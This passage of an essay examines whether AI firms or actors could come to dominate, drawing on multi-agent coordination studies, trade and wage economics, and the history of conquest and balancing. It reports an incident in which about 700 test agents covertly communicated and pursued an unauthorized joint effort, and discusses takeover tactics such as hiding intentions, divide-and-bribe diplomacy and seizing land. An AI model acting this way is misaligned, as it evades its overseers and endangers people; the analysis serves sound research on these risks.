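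The closest thing to a direct estimate of c comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2026 results Imas and colleagues report. He found that output rose with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. In the model, the corresponding power for a large firm is c. Doubling the number of agents would then multiply output by 1.4 to 1.6, and using ten times as many would multiply it by three to five. With φ at 7/4, the best team would have two to five agents. Adding agents also brought only about half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer.

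Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's estimate ignores speed, which is one of the main reasons to use a team. A company might pay for a hundred agents to do the work of twenty if it gets the result in a day rather than a week. But the comparison with longer reasoning suggests that a firm could also become much larger by using more computing power for each agent instead of running more agents, without anyone having to coordinate. Their model leaves this out. This approach would not suit some urgent work, however, because there is a limit to how fast one agent can think.

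### Agents that agree too easily

Adding copies helps most when each contributes something the others do not. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how often copies do. They borrowed a formula from survey statistics, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers and so tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers would. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers, then N agents provide as much independent evidence as

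N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

agents whose answers are unrelated. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents are worth 1.9 independent ones, and ten thousand agents are worth just under two.

On 724 difficult multiple-choice questions, thirty agents that debated their answers were worth about 1.2 independent agents, mainly because they agreed almost completely before they saw one another's answers. On 1,017 maths word problems, they disagreed much more at first. Thirty agents that reconsidered their own answers were worth about six independent ones, but thirty that debated were worth only 1.8, because they copied one another.

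Debate often improved the answers. To find out why, Bertalanič and Fortuna showed some agents answers to unrelated questions. These agents improved about as much as agents that reconsidered their own answers, so the gain seems to come from thinking again, not from the other agents' answers. Of the changes they tried, only mixing different models in one team raised the ceiling.

This is the best evidence so far that copies make the same mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about a firm that divides its work, because every agent in these tests answered the same question. Two copies that write different chapters of a manual do not need different opinions. Most of the models were also small, although the same pattern appeared in a more limited test of one of Google's Gemini models.

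Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed discussions between AI agents in fields including medicine, coding and finance. Many of the failures appeared only after the agents saw one another's answers. The agents settled on an answer too early, overruled a minority that was right, or kept a mistaken view of the problem from one round to the next. Because the study covered only failures, it can't show how often discussion helps. In these failures, the problem was mostly too much agreement, the opposite of what economists usually expect inside firms.

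Agents that work for different owners fail in additional ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares them with the teams that Cemri studied, whose agents shared a workspace and a single coordinator. Some failures happen in both settings, and some of these are more serious between owners. Others happen only when agents have separate owners or private information. Losing a shared conversation history can happen only in teams that have one. This suggests that AI will not remove the difference between working inside a firm and dealing with another firm, though a list of failure types does not show which arrangement is cheaper.

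### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

Much larger groups of agents have worked together without anyone planning it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately during a test found a way to communicate. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, or nearly 60 each, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorized common effort. The agents also came to share false beliefs about how the test would grade them. Imas and colleagues summarize the incident, drawing on reports that include one published that August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

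Imas and colleagues present this as a breakdown in coordination, because the agents were not doing their assigned work. That is fair from the owner's point of view, but about 700 agents pursued the same plan without a manager or a contract, which is a striking amount of cooperation. The model's c does not distinguish an owner's ability to direct a group of AIs from the AIs' ability to work with one another. The number of independent actors could depend on either. A group that cooperates well but ignores its owner would count as an actor of its own.

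The false beliefs fit the findings on copies that agree too easily. If most of the group accepts the same mistake, sending more messages may only strengthen it. We can learn little about productivity from the episode, because nobody knows how much the group achieved compared with 1,200 agents working alone, whether 700 was close to the most that could have worked together, or what the other 500 would have done with more time.

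### What the results say about stronger systems

The measurements are strong evidence against the idea that copies coordinate well just because they are copies. Agents in these teams usually run on the same model and work on the same task, yet they still lose information, repeat work and agree on wrong answers. This supports Hanson's objection that coordination can be poor even when everyone shares the same values. But the results do not test Dai's main claim that firms of AIs would avoid the costs of conflicting interests. The agents had no careers to protect and no reason to cheat one another, so those costs may have been absent.

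Ord's exponents describe particular systems that developers had trained mainly to work alone, so they may not hold for later systems. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said in a September 2026 interview with Patel that training agents to cooperate is difficult because they tend to settle into working independently. This makes sense because an agent that does the whole job itself gets a decent result at once, while dividing the job helps only after all the agents have learned to do their parts and combine them. Imas and colleagues report that Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. Better training methods could quickly improve how well agents work together, but nobody knows whether they will.

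Coordination also depends on how people design the team. In Kim's experiments, the same model did much better or worse depending on the task and whether its team had a leader, so it does not have a single value of c. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, list several ways to expand a system besides adding agents, including more rounds of interaction, more memory and a better underlying model. They also warn that theories of human organization may not transfer well to AI agents, partly because today's agents do not consistently keep to their assigned roles over long conversations.

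Evidence from real companies is even less direct. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups of the same age and have fewer layers of management. They say their model predicts this when AI is competent but coordinates poorly. However, a firm's size in the model includes its AI copies as well as its people, so a startup with ten employees and a thousand agents would be large in the model but small in staff figures. Imas and colleagues therefore want researchers to record how much firms spend on computing power for their agents as well as on wages.

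To outgrow human firms, an AI firm would need only a higher c than theirs, not a c above 1, because human groups also become less productive per person as they grow. Max Ringelmann, the French engineer after whom Bertalanič and Fortuna named their paper, found more than a century ago that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone.

Imas and colleagues suggest measuring how output changes with the number of identical copies, with the computing power per copy held fixed, and repeating the test for each new generation of models. This would show whether c is rising, which matters because a small rise could reorganize an economy already close to the threshold, and ordinary tests of skill might not detect it.

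Bertalanič and Fortuna predicted how a team of thirty would behave from tests with five or fewer, with an average error of at most 12%. But a firm that took over an industry might need millions of copies working for years, and even a good measurement of c on thirty agents in an afternoon might not hold for a group that large. Human firms had to invent accounting, middle management and separate divisions before they could grow to hundreds of thousands of people, and AI firms may need inventions of their own.

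## What gains from trade do and do not show

The English economist David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. By the same reasoning, an AI organization that could do everything itself might be better off buying some things from others. Some economists conclude that strong AIs would have a reason to trade with people and weaker organizations, and so to leave them in place.

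### A worked example

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or cook 1 meal. The AI is faster at both jobs, but it gives up 10 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only 1. Because she gives up less to cook a meal, the person has a comparative advantage in cooking.

Suppose one AI and ten people each work for an hour. If the AI splits its time equally between writing reports and cooking meals, it produces 50 reports and 5 meals. If the people do the same, together they produce 5 reports and 5 meals. Now suppose the AI only writes, the people only cook, and the AI buys 5 of their meals for 5 reports each. The AI ends up with 75 reports and 5 meals, and the people end up with 25 reports and 5 meals. Everyone eats as much as before, and there are 45 more reports.

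Both sides gain at any price between 1 and 10 reports per meal, but the price determines which side gains more. At a price of 9, the people get 40 of the 45 extra reports, and at a price of 2, the AI gets 40. The price depends on supply, demand and competition. If the owners of many AIs want more meals than people can cook, they will bid the price up towards 10, since an AI gives up 10 reports for each meal it cooks. If one company owns all the AIs, the people have no other buyer, and it can offer them barely more than 1 report per meal.

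The gains from trade do not determine how many owners AI will have, though the number of owners affects how the gains are shared. If one company owned the AI and employed all ten people, its head office could assign the same jobs and get the same 45 extra reports without any trade. Ricardo's argument is about who should do which job. Whether the AI and the ten people work for one organization or eleven depends on other things, such as the costs of using markets and of managing people.

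### Would AIs specialize?

The people and the AI gain from trade because they give up different numbers of reports to cook a meal. Two copies of the same AI would each give up 10 reports per meal, so neither could gain by buying meals from the other, even if they had different owners.

Adam Smith explained specialization differently. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that people differ mostly because they do different work, and that a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike as small children. People who stick to one job get better with practice, waste less time switching between tasks, and are more likely to think of tools that make the work easier. He described a workshop where ten men divided up the steps of making pins and produced 48,000 a day, although none of them could have made twenty a day alone.

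Adam Smith pointed out that the size of the market limits how far people can specialize. A porter could find enough work only in a large town, while a farmer in the remote Highlands had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer.

Copying removes some of these reasons to specialize, because copies can share what they learn. An AI can also switch jobs quickly, although it may have to read a lot of documents first. But copying also makes specialists much cheaper to produce, because a developer can train a specialist AI once and copy it, while an employer has to train every human specialist separately.

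Suppose a general-purpose AI uses $3 of computing power to review a contract, while a specialist that costs $10 million to train uses $1. The specialist recovers its training cost after 5 million contracts. A developer selling to the whole world could easily find that many, but probably not for contracts about one rare type of pump. Adam Smith's limit would therefore still apply to AIs, but many more kinds of work would be common enough to support a specialist.

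Whether one model would fill every role also depends on how uneven its skills are. Imas and colleagues stress that people are good at different things, whereas copies of one model share the same strengths and weaknesses. An AI with a skill of 4 at both coding and writing is far better than any of their coders or writers working alone, but an evenly mixed human team scores 5 on competence, compared with 4 for a thousand copies of the AI. A firm would use one model for everything only if that model came close to the best specialist in each job, or if training specialists cost too much.

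A single developer could supply all the specialized AIs, which would then be no more independent than the departments of a company. AIs are more likely to specialize under separate owners when their work depends on something that others cannot copy, such as a hospital's records or a mine. The owner of the records or the mine would have something to sell even if everyone's AIs were equally skilled. But this specialization results from ownership that is already divided, so it can't explain why ownership would stay divided.

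### What would happen to wages

The economics blogger Noah Smith is the best-known defender of the view that people would still have something to sell. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because there would never be enough computing power to do everything.

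He imagined an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so it makes sense to let the human see the patient.

The human doctor keeps this work only as long as the AI's best use remains valuable. A fifth of the AI's computing power could do as much doctoring as the human does. While all of that computing power can earn $2,000 in engineering, a fifth of it is worth $400, too much to use on a $200 appointment. If computing power became so plentiful that its best use paid only $100, the same fifth would be worth $20, and the human doctor could not charge more than that.

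The economist Pascual Restrepo studied the general case, in which computing power can do all the work that matters for growth. As computing power expands, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and the share of income paid as wages approaches zero.

These results are compatible with high wages. In the earlier example, an hour of a person's cooking saves the AI six minutes, in which it can write 10 reports, so her hour is worth up to 10 reports. If the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs, it can still write only 10 reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, so her hour is worth the same as before, while the AI produces ten times as much. If it becomes ten times faster only at writing, her hour is worth up to 100 reports. If it becomes ten times faster only at cooking, it can write just 1 report in the time it takes to cook a meal, and neither side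 can gain from trade any more.

A shrinking share of income matters for who dominates, even if nobody's wage falls. A company that owned 90% of the world's computing power could trade with everyone else and still control more resources than all of them combined.

Smith's critics often say that computing power will become too cheap for his argument to work. He answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for whatever AI does best, so the value of AI's time rises without limit. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this answer considers only half of the problem. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he points out that economists hold two beliefs with opposite implications for AI labour. When a population grows, the extra workers find new things to do, which suggests AI labour would stay expensive. But when manufacturers make more of a product,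 they usually learn to make it more cheaply, which suggests AI labour would become cheap.

AI labour can do what a workforce does, but companies manufacture it like a product. Its price therefore depends on whether AIs find new uses for their labour faster than factories can build chips and robots. If the price stays high, people keep a well-paid niche, but if it falls far enough, they can't earn enough to eat. Byrnes guesses that the computing power and electricity for a superhuman AI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, though he admits nobody knows. He thinks the race between supply and demand would make the economy more than double every year, a conclusion most economists find absurd.

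Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, attributes part of the disagreement to the words "labor" and "capital". Economists who classify AI as capital may assume that it will behave like earlier machines, but he thinks an AI that can found and run companies would not.

Smith concedes part of this. He describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages hold up as long as machines need people for some tasks, then drop suddenly when machines take over the last one. Wages stay above zero because people still have a comparative advantage in something, but they may not be enough to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that we cannot infer wages, the number of jobs or how the gains are divided from the principle of comparative advantage.

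People may keep some jobs because customers want a human to do them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* mentions entertainment, professional sport and companionship. Byrnes doubts that such jobs could support everyone, because the customers would mostly be other people. If people earned money only from each other and spent it on things that AIs made, they would gradually run out of money. To avoid this, they would also need to own capital or receive some of the income that AIs produce.

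### Land and energy that could run more AIs

Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because the land and labour needed to keep a horse had become worth more than the work it did. Ricardo's arithmetic does not account for this because it assumes that both parties will continue to exist, whatever it costs to support them.

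Suppose the land and energy that support the person in the example could instead run a tenth of an AI. An AI can work around the clock, so that tenth could write 240 reports a day. The person earns fewer than 80 reports by cooking for eight hours, because she has to eat some of the meals. If she rents the land, she will lose it to someone who wants to run AIs there. If she owns it, she can stop cooking and rent it out for up to 240 reports a day, which would buy at least 24 meals.

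With secure property, the AI's productivity makes her rich if she owns land but homeless if she rents it. If the AI can take the land, it gets the 240 reports without paying rent, whereas trading with her could save it at most 72 reports a day (9 on each of 8 meals). Trade does produce gains, but they are worth less than what she needs to stay alive.

The figure of a tenth of an AI is invented, but it may not be far-fetched. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that much land would supply very roughly 15 to 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about ten of the chips used in AI data centres. Nobody knows how many chips it would take to match a person at every job. For now, data-centre builders have plenty of cheaper land, and chips are scarcer than places to put them. Smith relies on this scarcity, noting that the cost of a chip factory has doubled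 about every four years, so buying up energy isn't enough to get more computing power.

If that changed, he agrees that people could end up like horses. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he said the main economic danger was that AI would take too much land and energy, and called for legal limits on data centres. He expects governments to impose such limits if people's lives are at stake, and thinks AI owners with robot armies are unlikely to overthrow those governments.

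Yudkowsky thinks that people would have no such protection against a superintelligence that did not care about them. He argued this in a series of posts in 2024, later published as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. The posts responded to the claim that AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77, and points out that Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it.

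People might hope to buy the sunlight by selling something to the AIs. Yudkowsky replies that this works only if the AIs can't get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. He accepts Ricardo's arithmetic, and gives an example in which two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade saves the more productive country 1 hour of work out of 26 and the other 5 out of 50. But he doubts that people could use $77 worth of sunlight to make things that a superintelligence values more than what it could make with the same sunlight.

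His argument shows that trade is not always the stronger party's best option. He assumes that taking the sunlight would take little effort because he imagines AIs far stronger than people. A company using AIs slightly better than its rivals' would be in a very different position.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett expects trade to continue, with people taking part mainly by spending money rather than by working. He thinks people will become economically obsolete and lose most of their power, but that this will happen peacefully, and they will live on their property and government benefits as retired people do today. Barnett agrees with Yudkowsky that AIs will not need people's work, but they disagree about whether a legal system that includes AIs would continue to respect people's property.

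Barnett has also said that the number of AI individuals depends on how one counts them, just as an ant colony can be counted as one unit or as many ants. People could buy things from AI in a shared market whether there were billions of independent AIs or only one.

### When would a stronger party rather trade?

Suppose a field is worth 100 to an AI and 20 to its owner. Both gain if the AI buys it at any price between 20 and 100. If taking it by force would cost the AI 60, including damage to the field, the AI would rather buy it at any price below 60. If taking it would cost only 15, the AI will not pay more than 15. The owner would normally refuse that price, but she accepts because she would otherwise lose the field for nothing. Both cases end in trade, but in the second she is worse off than if the AI had never wanted her field. The price depends on how well she could resist as well as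 on how much the field is worth.

Because fighting is wasteful, there is always some price in this example that both sides prefer to a fight. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why states go to war anyway. Each side may misjudge the other's strength, partly because both have reasons to bluff. The stronger side may also be unable to make a promise the weaker side can trust. A rapidly improving AI would have the second problem in an extreme form. If taking the field costs 60 this year and 1 next year, a promise to pay rent for a decade is worth very little, and the owner may prefer to fight while she still has a chance.

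The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he considers an AI that cares nothing for people and wants the zinc they mine. If a government can punish theft, and loses less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but other AIs are equally strong, people can move some of their mining to a rival's territory. An AI that thinks ahead will then take only part of the zinc, so that people stay. If it has no rivals, it may still tax people lightly enough that they keep mining, as a dictator who expects a long reign might.

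Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year from people who have little reason to work, and T what it gets each year from a tax. If δ is the value that the AI places on a unit of zinc next year compared with one now, it prefers to tax when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10. The AI then taxes people if it values next year's zinc at about 78% or more of this year's (a δ of at least about 0.78). Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they do not age. He warns that developers who give AIs only short-term aims to make them safer might therefore encourage them to steal.

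The model assumes that the AI gets less after a theft than from a tax, because people stop working and nobody replaces them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that the AI has better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. If it could run the mines itself and get 40 a year, it would do better every year by stealing, so it would steal however patient it was. Patience protects people only while their work is worth more to the AI than their land and energy. An AI that fears being overtaken by a rival might also have to care about the short term, so competition between AIs could give people somewhere to go but also make them less safe.

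Thompson considers an AI that deals with people only once and is too strong for them to resist. People can refuse to mine more zinc than they need until the AI pays in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. This is a good strategy against an AI that wants people's future work, but it doesn't protect them if the AI wants something that already exists, such as the land or the ore in the ground.

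Trade can flourish in both of these cases, though they differ in how many independent powers they contain. People can move between rival AIs only if several powers already exist. A world in which a single AI taxes everyone is a singleton, even though people still work and own things.

A strong AI might also hold back because it could not trust its own agents. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, starts from an economy in which the strong can take whatever they want from the weak. An AI that wanted only a limited amount would leave the rest. One that wanted more might need to create a specialist AI to seize it. According to Thompson's summary, Gans concludes that the first AI might decide against this because it could not control the second. This would restrain AIs that cannot control their agents, but it would do little to restrain an AI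 that could rely on copies of itself.

The argument from gains from trade is stronger between AIs of similar power than between AIs and people, because each AI could inflict heavy losses on the other if it tried to seize something. Bystanders can also deter seizure by refusing to trade with a thief. Suppose the AI that could take the field for 15 also earns 50 from trading with others, and would lose half of that if it became known as a thief. Taking the field would then cost it 40 in total, so it would be willing to pay more than the 20 that the owner needs. This protection weakens as the AI learns to make what it now buys, because it then loses less when others refuse to deal with it.

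## Why bids for world rule failed, and where conquest succeeded

Trading partners can punish a thief by refusing to deal with it, but states have never relied on that alone. They have no police force above them, so a state that fears a stronger neighbour arms itself or looks for allies. Many scholars of international relations think this balancing is the main reason no state has ruled the world. Other possible reasons are that power weakens with distance, that conquered land can cost more to hold than it brings in, and that people who want different things from a government dislike sharing one.

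### Coalitions against the strongest state

The usual examples of balancing come from Europe. By the 1540s the emperor Charles V headed the Habsburg family, which ruled Spain, the Low Countries, Austria, much of Italy and a growing empire in the Americas. The Catholic king of France, whose kingdom had Habsburg land on nearly every side, allied with the Muslim Ottoman sultan. German Protestant princes later joined France and drove Charles out of Innsbruck. He gave up his thrones a few years later, and his son and his brother divided the lands.

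Napoleon did best while his enemies fought him separately. He beat Austria in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Russia in 1807. In 1813, after he had lost most of an army of about 600,000 in Russia, all three fought him together, partly funded by Britain, and won. Germany conquered most of Europe by 1941, but then faced an alliance of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, which had agreed on very little before the war. By 1942 the Allies produced roughly twice as much as Germany and its partners.

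Even the strongest powers of the last two centuries probably never produced more than the rest of the world combined. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain produced about 9% of the world's output at its peak around 1870, and its whole empire, including India, produced between a fifth and a quarter. The United States produced about 27% in 1950. Its share was higher in 1945, when much of Europe and Japan was in ruins, with estimates ranging from about a third to a half.

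A country's share of world output is a poor guide to whom it can defeat. In 1820 China produced about a third of the world's output, a larger share than Britain ever had. Two decades later Britain won a war against China with about 20,000 soldiers and dictated the peace terms.

An AI actor that tried to dominate would give others the same reason to unite against it, but they might notice too late. Everyone could see Charles's lands and Napoleon's army, whereas outsiders may not know how capable a company's unreleased AI is. But a coalition might have an unusually good way to hold an AI actor back. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, notes that one Taiwanese company makes 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and that one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. A coalition that included Taiwan and the Netherlands could stop an AI actor from buying more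 chips, at least until it learned to make its own, though it would keep those it already had.

### Distance and the cost of holding land

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that a state's power declines as it moves further from home. Suppose state A has a strength of 100 at its capital and state B has 70 at its own, 1,000 kilometres away. If each loses 5 for every 100 kilometres, A can bring only 50 to B's capital, and B survives. The two are equally strong 800 kilometres from A's capital, so one might expect the border to be there. If they lost only 2 for every 100 kilometres, A could bring 80 to B's capital and conquer it. In general, the stronger state wins outright when

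A − B > c·D

where A and B are the strengths at home, D is the distance between the capitals, and c is the loss per kilometre.

The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that better transport, communications and weapons reduce this loss, which makes large empires easier to build. The effect of geography also depends on technology. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History* that the Aegean Sea helped keep Persia out of Greece, while the Romans made the whole Mediterranean a route as useful as their roads.

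For an AI actor, c would depend on the kind of power it used. A cyberattack is as strong on the other side of the world as next door, so its c is close to zero. Drones and robots still need fuel, spare parts and somewhere to land, so their c is higher. Distance would hardly limit an AI actor that could win without moving much equipment, but it would limit one that had to occupy territory much as it limits armies now.

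Occupying territory takes a lot of people. The US Army's 2006 manual on fighting insurgents suggested at least 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, occupying the whole world would take more than 160 million people, about six times the number of soldiers now on active duty worldwide. But most empires needed far fewer because they used local people to do the work. Around 1900, Britain governed nearly 300 million Indians with about a thousand senior officials.

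Scholars disagree about whether conquest is still profitable. In 1943 Germany took more than a third of French output, while French officials and police did much of the work of running the country. But some modern occupations have cost the occupier far more than they earned.

The people who run an empire can also threaten it. Roman generals in distant provinces had armies of their own, and between 235 and 284 more than twenty men became emperor, mostly by winning soldiers' support. Governors who were copies of one AI and shared its aim would have no reason to rebel. This might be the largest advantage an AI empire would have over a human one, but it depends on the copies keeping the same aim after years in different provinces.

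War-weariness has also ended empires. France had about 400,000 soldiers in Algeria and had largely beaten the rebels in the field, but French voters were tired of the war, and Algeria became independent in 1962. The United States had its largest share of world output in 1945, but it cut its armed forces from about 12 million to 1.6 million within two years, partly because soldiers and their families wanted them home. A government that fought with robots would not face this pressure from families. Carvalho thinks AI and humanoid robots could, for the first time, break the link between a country's military power and the size, health and skill of its population. Rulers would then have less reason to care what their people thought about a war. They would still have to pay for the robots, but taxpayers usually tolerate expensive wars for longer than deadly ones.

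### People who want different governments

In their 1997 article *On the Number and Size of Nations*, the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore studied how large countries would be without conquest. They argue that a large country is cheaper to run per person because more people share the cost of its government. But its people also want more varied things, so more of them live under policies they dislike.

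Suppose 100 million people are spread evenly along a line of opinion that is 100 units long. A government costs $100 million a year, however many people it serves, and it chooses the policy in the middle of its own stretch of the line. Each person loses $1 for every unit between that policy and the one she would prefer. With one world government, everyone pays $1 in tax and loses $25 on average from unwanted policies. With five countries, each covering 20 units, everyone pays $5 in tax and loses $5 on average, so the total cost falls from $26 to $10. If a government costs k for each million people on a unit of the line, and people lose a for each unit of distance, the best size is

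s = 2√(k/a)

which is 20 units here, since k is 100 and a is 1. If people cared 25 times less about policy, with a at 0.04, the best size would be 100 units, or one country for the whole world.

Alesina and Spolaore found that when people choose borders by majority vote, they end up with about 40% more countries than would be best. People far from the centre pay the same tax as everyone else and get less of what they want, so they tend to prefer a smaller country. Dictators who can ignore such people build countries that are too large. Free trade also makes small countries more practical because their firms can sell to the whole world. This may help explain why the number of countries rose from 74 in 1946 to more than 190 today.

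For copies of one AI that all wanted the same thing, a would be zero and the best size would have no limit. But an AI that ruled the world would also rule people, who would still disagree with one another. It could ignore them, as dictators do, or use its low administrative costs to give each town different policies. Either way, differences of opinion would limit the size of its state much less than they limit a democracy's. The model also leaves out armies, so it can't show whether an AI could come to rule the world.

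### Places that one power did unite

Balancing may look more reliable than it is because the theory came from European history, which can't show whether it also works elsewhere. A group of historians and political scientists therefore collected evidence from other places. The journal article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) presents the results, and Kaufman's book contains the eight full studies. They cover the Assyrian Empire, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, China before 221 BC, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, East Asia from 1300 to 1900, and (in two studies) the rise of Rome.

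Kaufman and colleagues write that in the systems of states they studied, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Assyria came to dominate the Middle East, the Maurya dynasty most of India, Qin the Chinese states, and Rome the Mediterranean. By their standards, states formed one system if each had to take the others' behaviour into account when making plans, and a system was mainly hierarchical if a single state dominated most of it politically and militarily. A hegemon only had to control other states' foreign policy.

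Their explanations for why balancing fails mostly concern how hard it is for states to cooperate. Suppose a rising power threatens five states, each of which would lose 100 if that power won. Each state can spend 30 on an army that makes the rising power 10 percentage points less likely to win. Each army is then worth 10 to the state that pays for it and 50 to all five together. All five would gain if everyone paid, but each does better by leaving the spending to the others.

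States may also disagree about which power is the real threat, or side with a distant strong state against a weaker neighbor. They could copy the rising power's reforms, but people who benefit from the old system usually resist.

The political scientist Victoria Hui attributes Qin's victory over the other Chinese states to reforms that gave its ruler far more soldiers and taxes from the same land. In the middle of the fourth century BC, Qin was one of seven major states and not an especially advanced one. Its minister Shang Yang registered every household, conscripted the men, gave land and rank to soldiers who killed enemies, and replaced hereditary lords with appointed officials. Hui contrasts this with early modern Europe, where rulers at war more often relied on borrowing, mercenaries and the sale of government offices, all of which weakened them later.

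The other Chinese states formed alliances against Qin, but Qin broke them up with bribes, threats and offers of land, and it befriended distant states while attacking nearby ones. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered the remaining six one by one. Qi, the furthest away, stayed out of the fighting until it was the only one left, and ancient historians say that Qin had bribed its chief minister. An AI actor could use the same tactics by approaching governments one at a time and offering each a good deal on its services.

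Balancing even helped Rome to dominate Greece. Around 200 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum feared the king of Macedon and asked Rome to intervene. Rome defeated him, and within about fifty years it controlled Greece. Rome also turned the people it conquered into soldiers. Its Italian allies supplied troops instead of paying tribute, and the Greek historian Polybius estimated that Rome could call on more than 700,000 men in 225 BC. It lost perhaps 50,000 men in one day at Cannae and still won the war against Hannibal. An AI actor might turn conquests into strength much faster, because it could run more copies on any data centre it captured, whereas Rome needed generations to make its subjects loyal.

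This evidence gives good reason to doubt that balancing always works, but weaker reason to think that one power usually wins everything. Rome at its height never conquered the Parthian Empire on its eastern border, so it dominated most of a region without being a singleton. Korea and Vietnam accepted the supremacy of China's Ming dynasty but largely governed themselves. The choice of cases also matters. The Maya cities fought one another for centuries without any of them uniting the rest, and a study of them might have pointed the other way.

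Domination often did not last either. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after it united China, although the Han dynasty soon reunited the empire. Assyria fell to the Babylonians and the Medes within a few decades of its greatest extent. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, find that single powers rose over the others in all complex, hierarchical systems of states, but in a sequence of rises and declines.

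### From regions to the whole world

Every region in these studies had other societies outside it. Kaufman and colleagues think this sometimes protected smaller states, because an expanding empire met new opponents at its edges. In Europe, Russia and later the United States joined the fight against whichever power was about to win. The world as a whole has no outsiders, so a state that defeated all the existing powers would not meet a new one.

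Nobody has conquered the world, but this is only weak evidence that nobody could. States on every continent have been in regular contact for only about 500 years, and only in the last two centuries or so could any of them send large armies quickly around the world. Hui's study of China covers more than four centuries, and for most of that time no state had conquered all the others. Suppose a system had a one in five chance of falling under a single power in any century. It would still have about a one in three chance of avoiding this for 500 years, and almost a two in three chance of avoiding it for 200.

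Researchers still disagree about how much balancing matters today. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about a review of four books, concludes that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory but that there is a case for a weak one. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the United States faces no meaningful balancing because other states have neither formed alliances against it nor armed themselves in ways that constrain it. The Cato Institute published a reply that rejects their view that the world has only one superpower. Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (January 2026) that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

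Stephen Walt argues that states balance against threats more than against power alone. If he is right, many countries could tolerate a very strong AI actor as long as it seemed friendly. That would help an actor that hid its intentions until it was too strong to stop.

### Small forces and large conquests

Some conquerors began with far less power than Qin or Rome. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo criticizes as simplistic the model in which an actor can take over the world militarily only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. His counterexamples are Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about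 a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized Goa, Malacca and other ports around the Indian Ocean, aiming to control its trade.

Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' technology was better but not overwhelming, especially in Albuquerque's case, since the Ottomans had guns as well. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have conquered Mexico. He suggests the Europeans also relied on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. They knew which promises they could break and which groups they could turn against each other. An AI with a similar advantage in cunning might likewise take over after starting with very few resources. He suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers end up in charge.

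The most common objection is that European diseases were the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque. He adds that even a 90% loss of population would have left the Aztecs with a tenth of their strength, while Cortés faced odds far worse than ten to one. Critics answer that a society that loses most of its people also loses its leaders and its ability to organize, so its strength falls by much more than its population. For a while Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading several histories.

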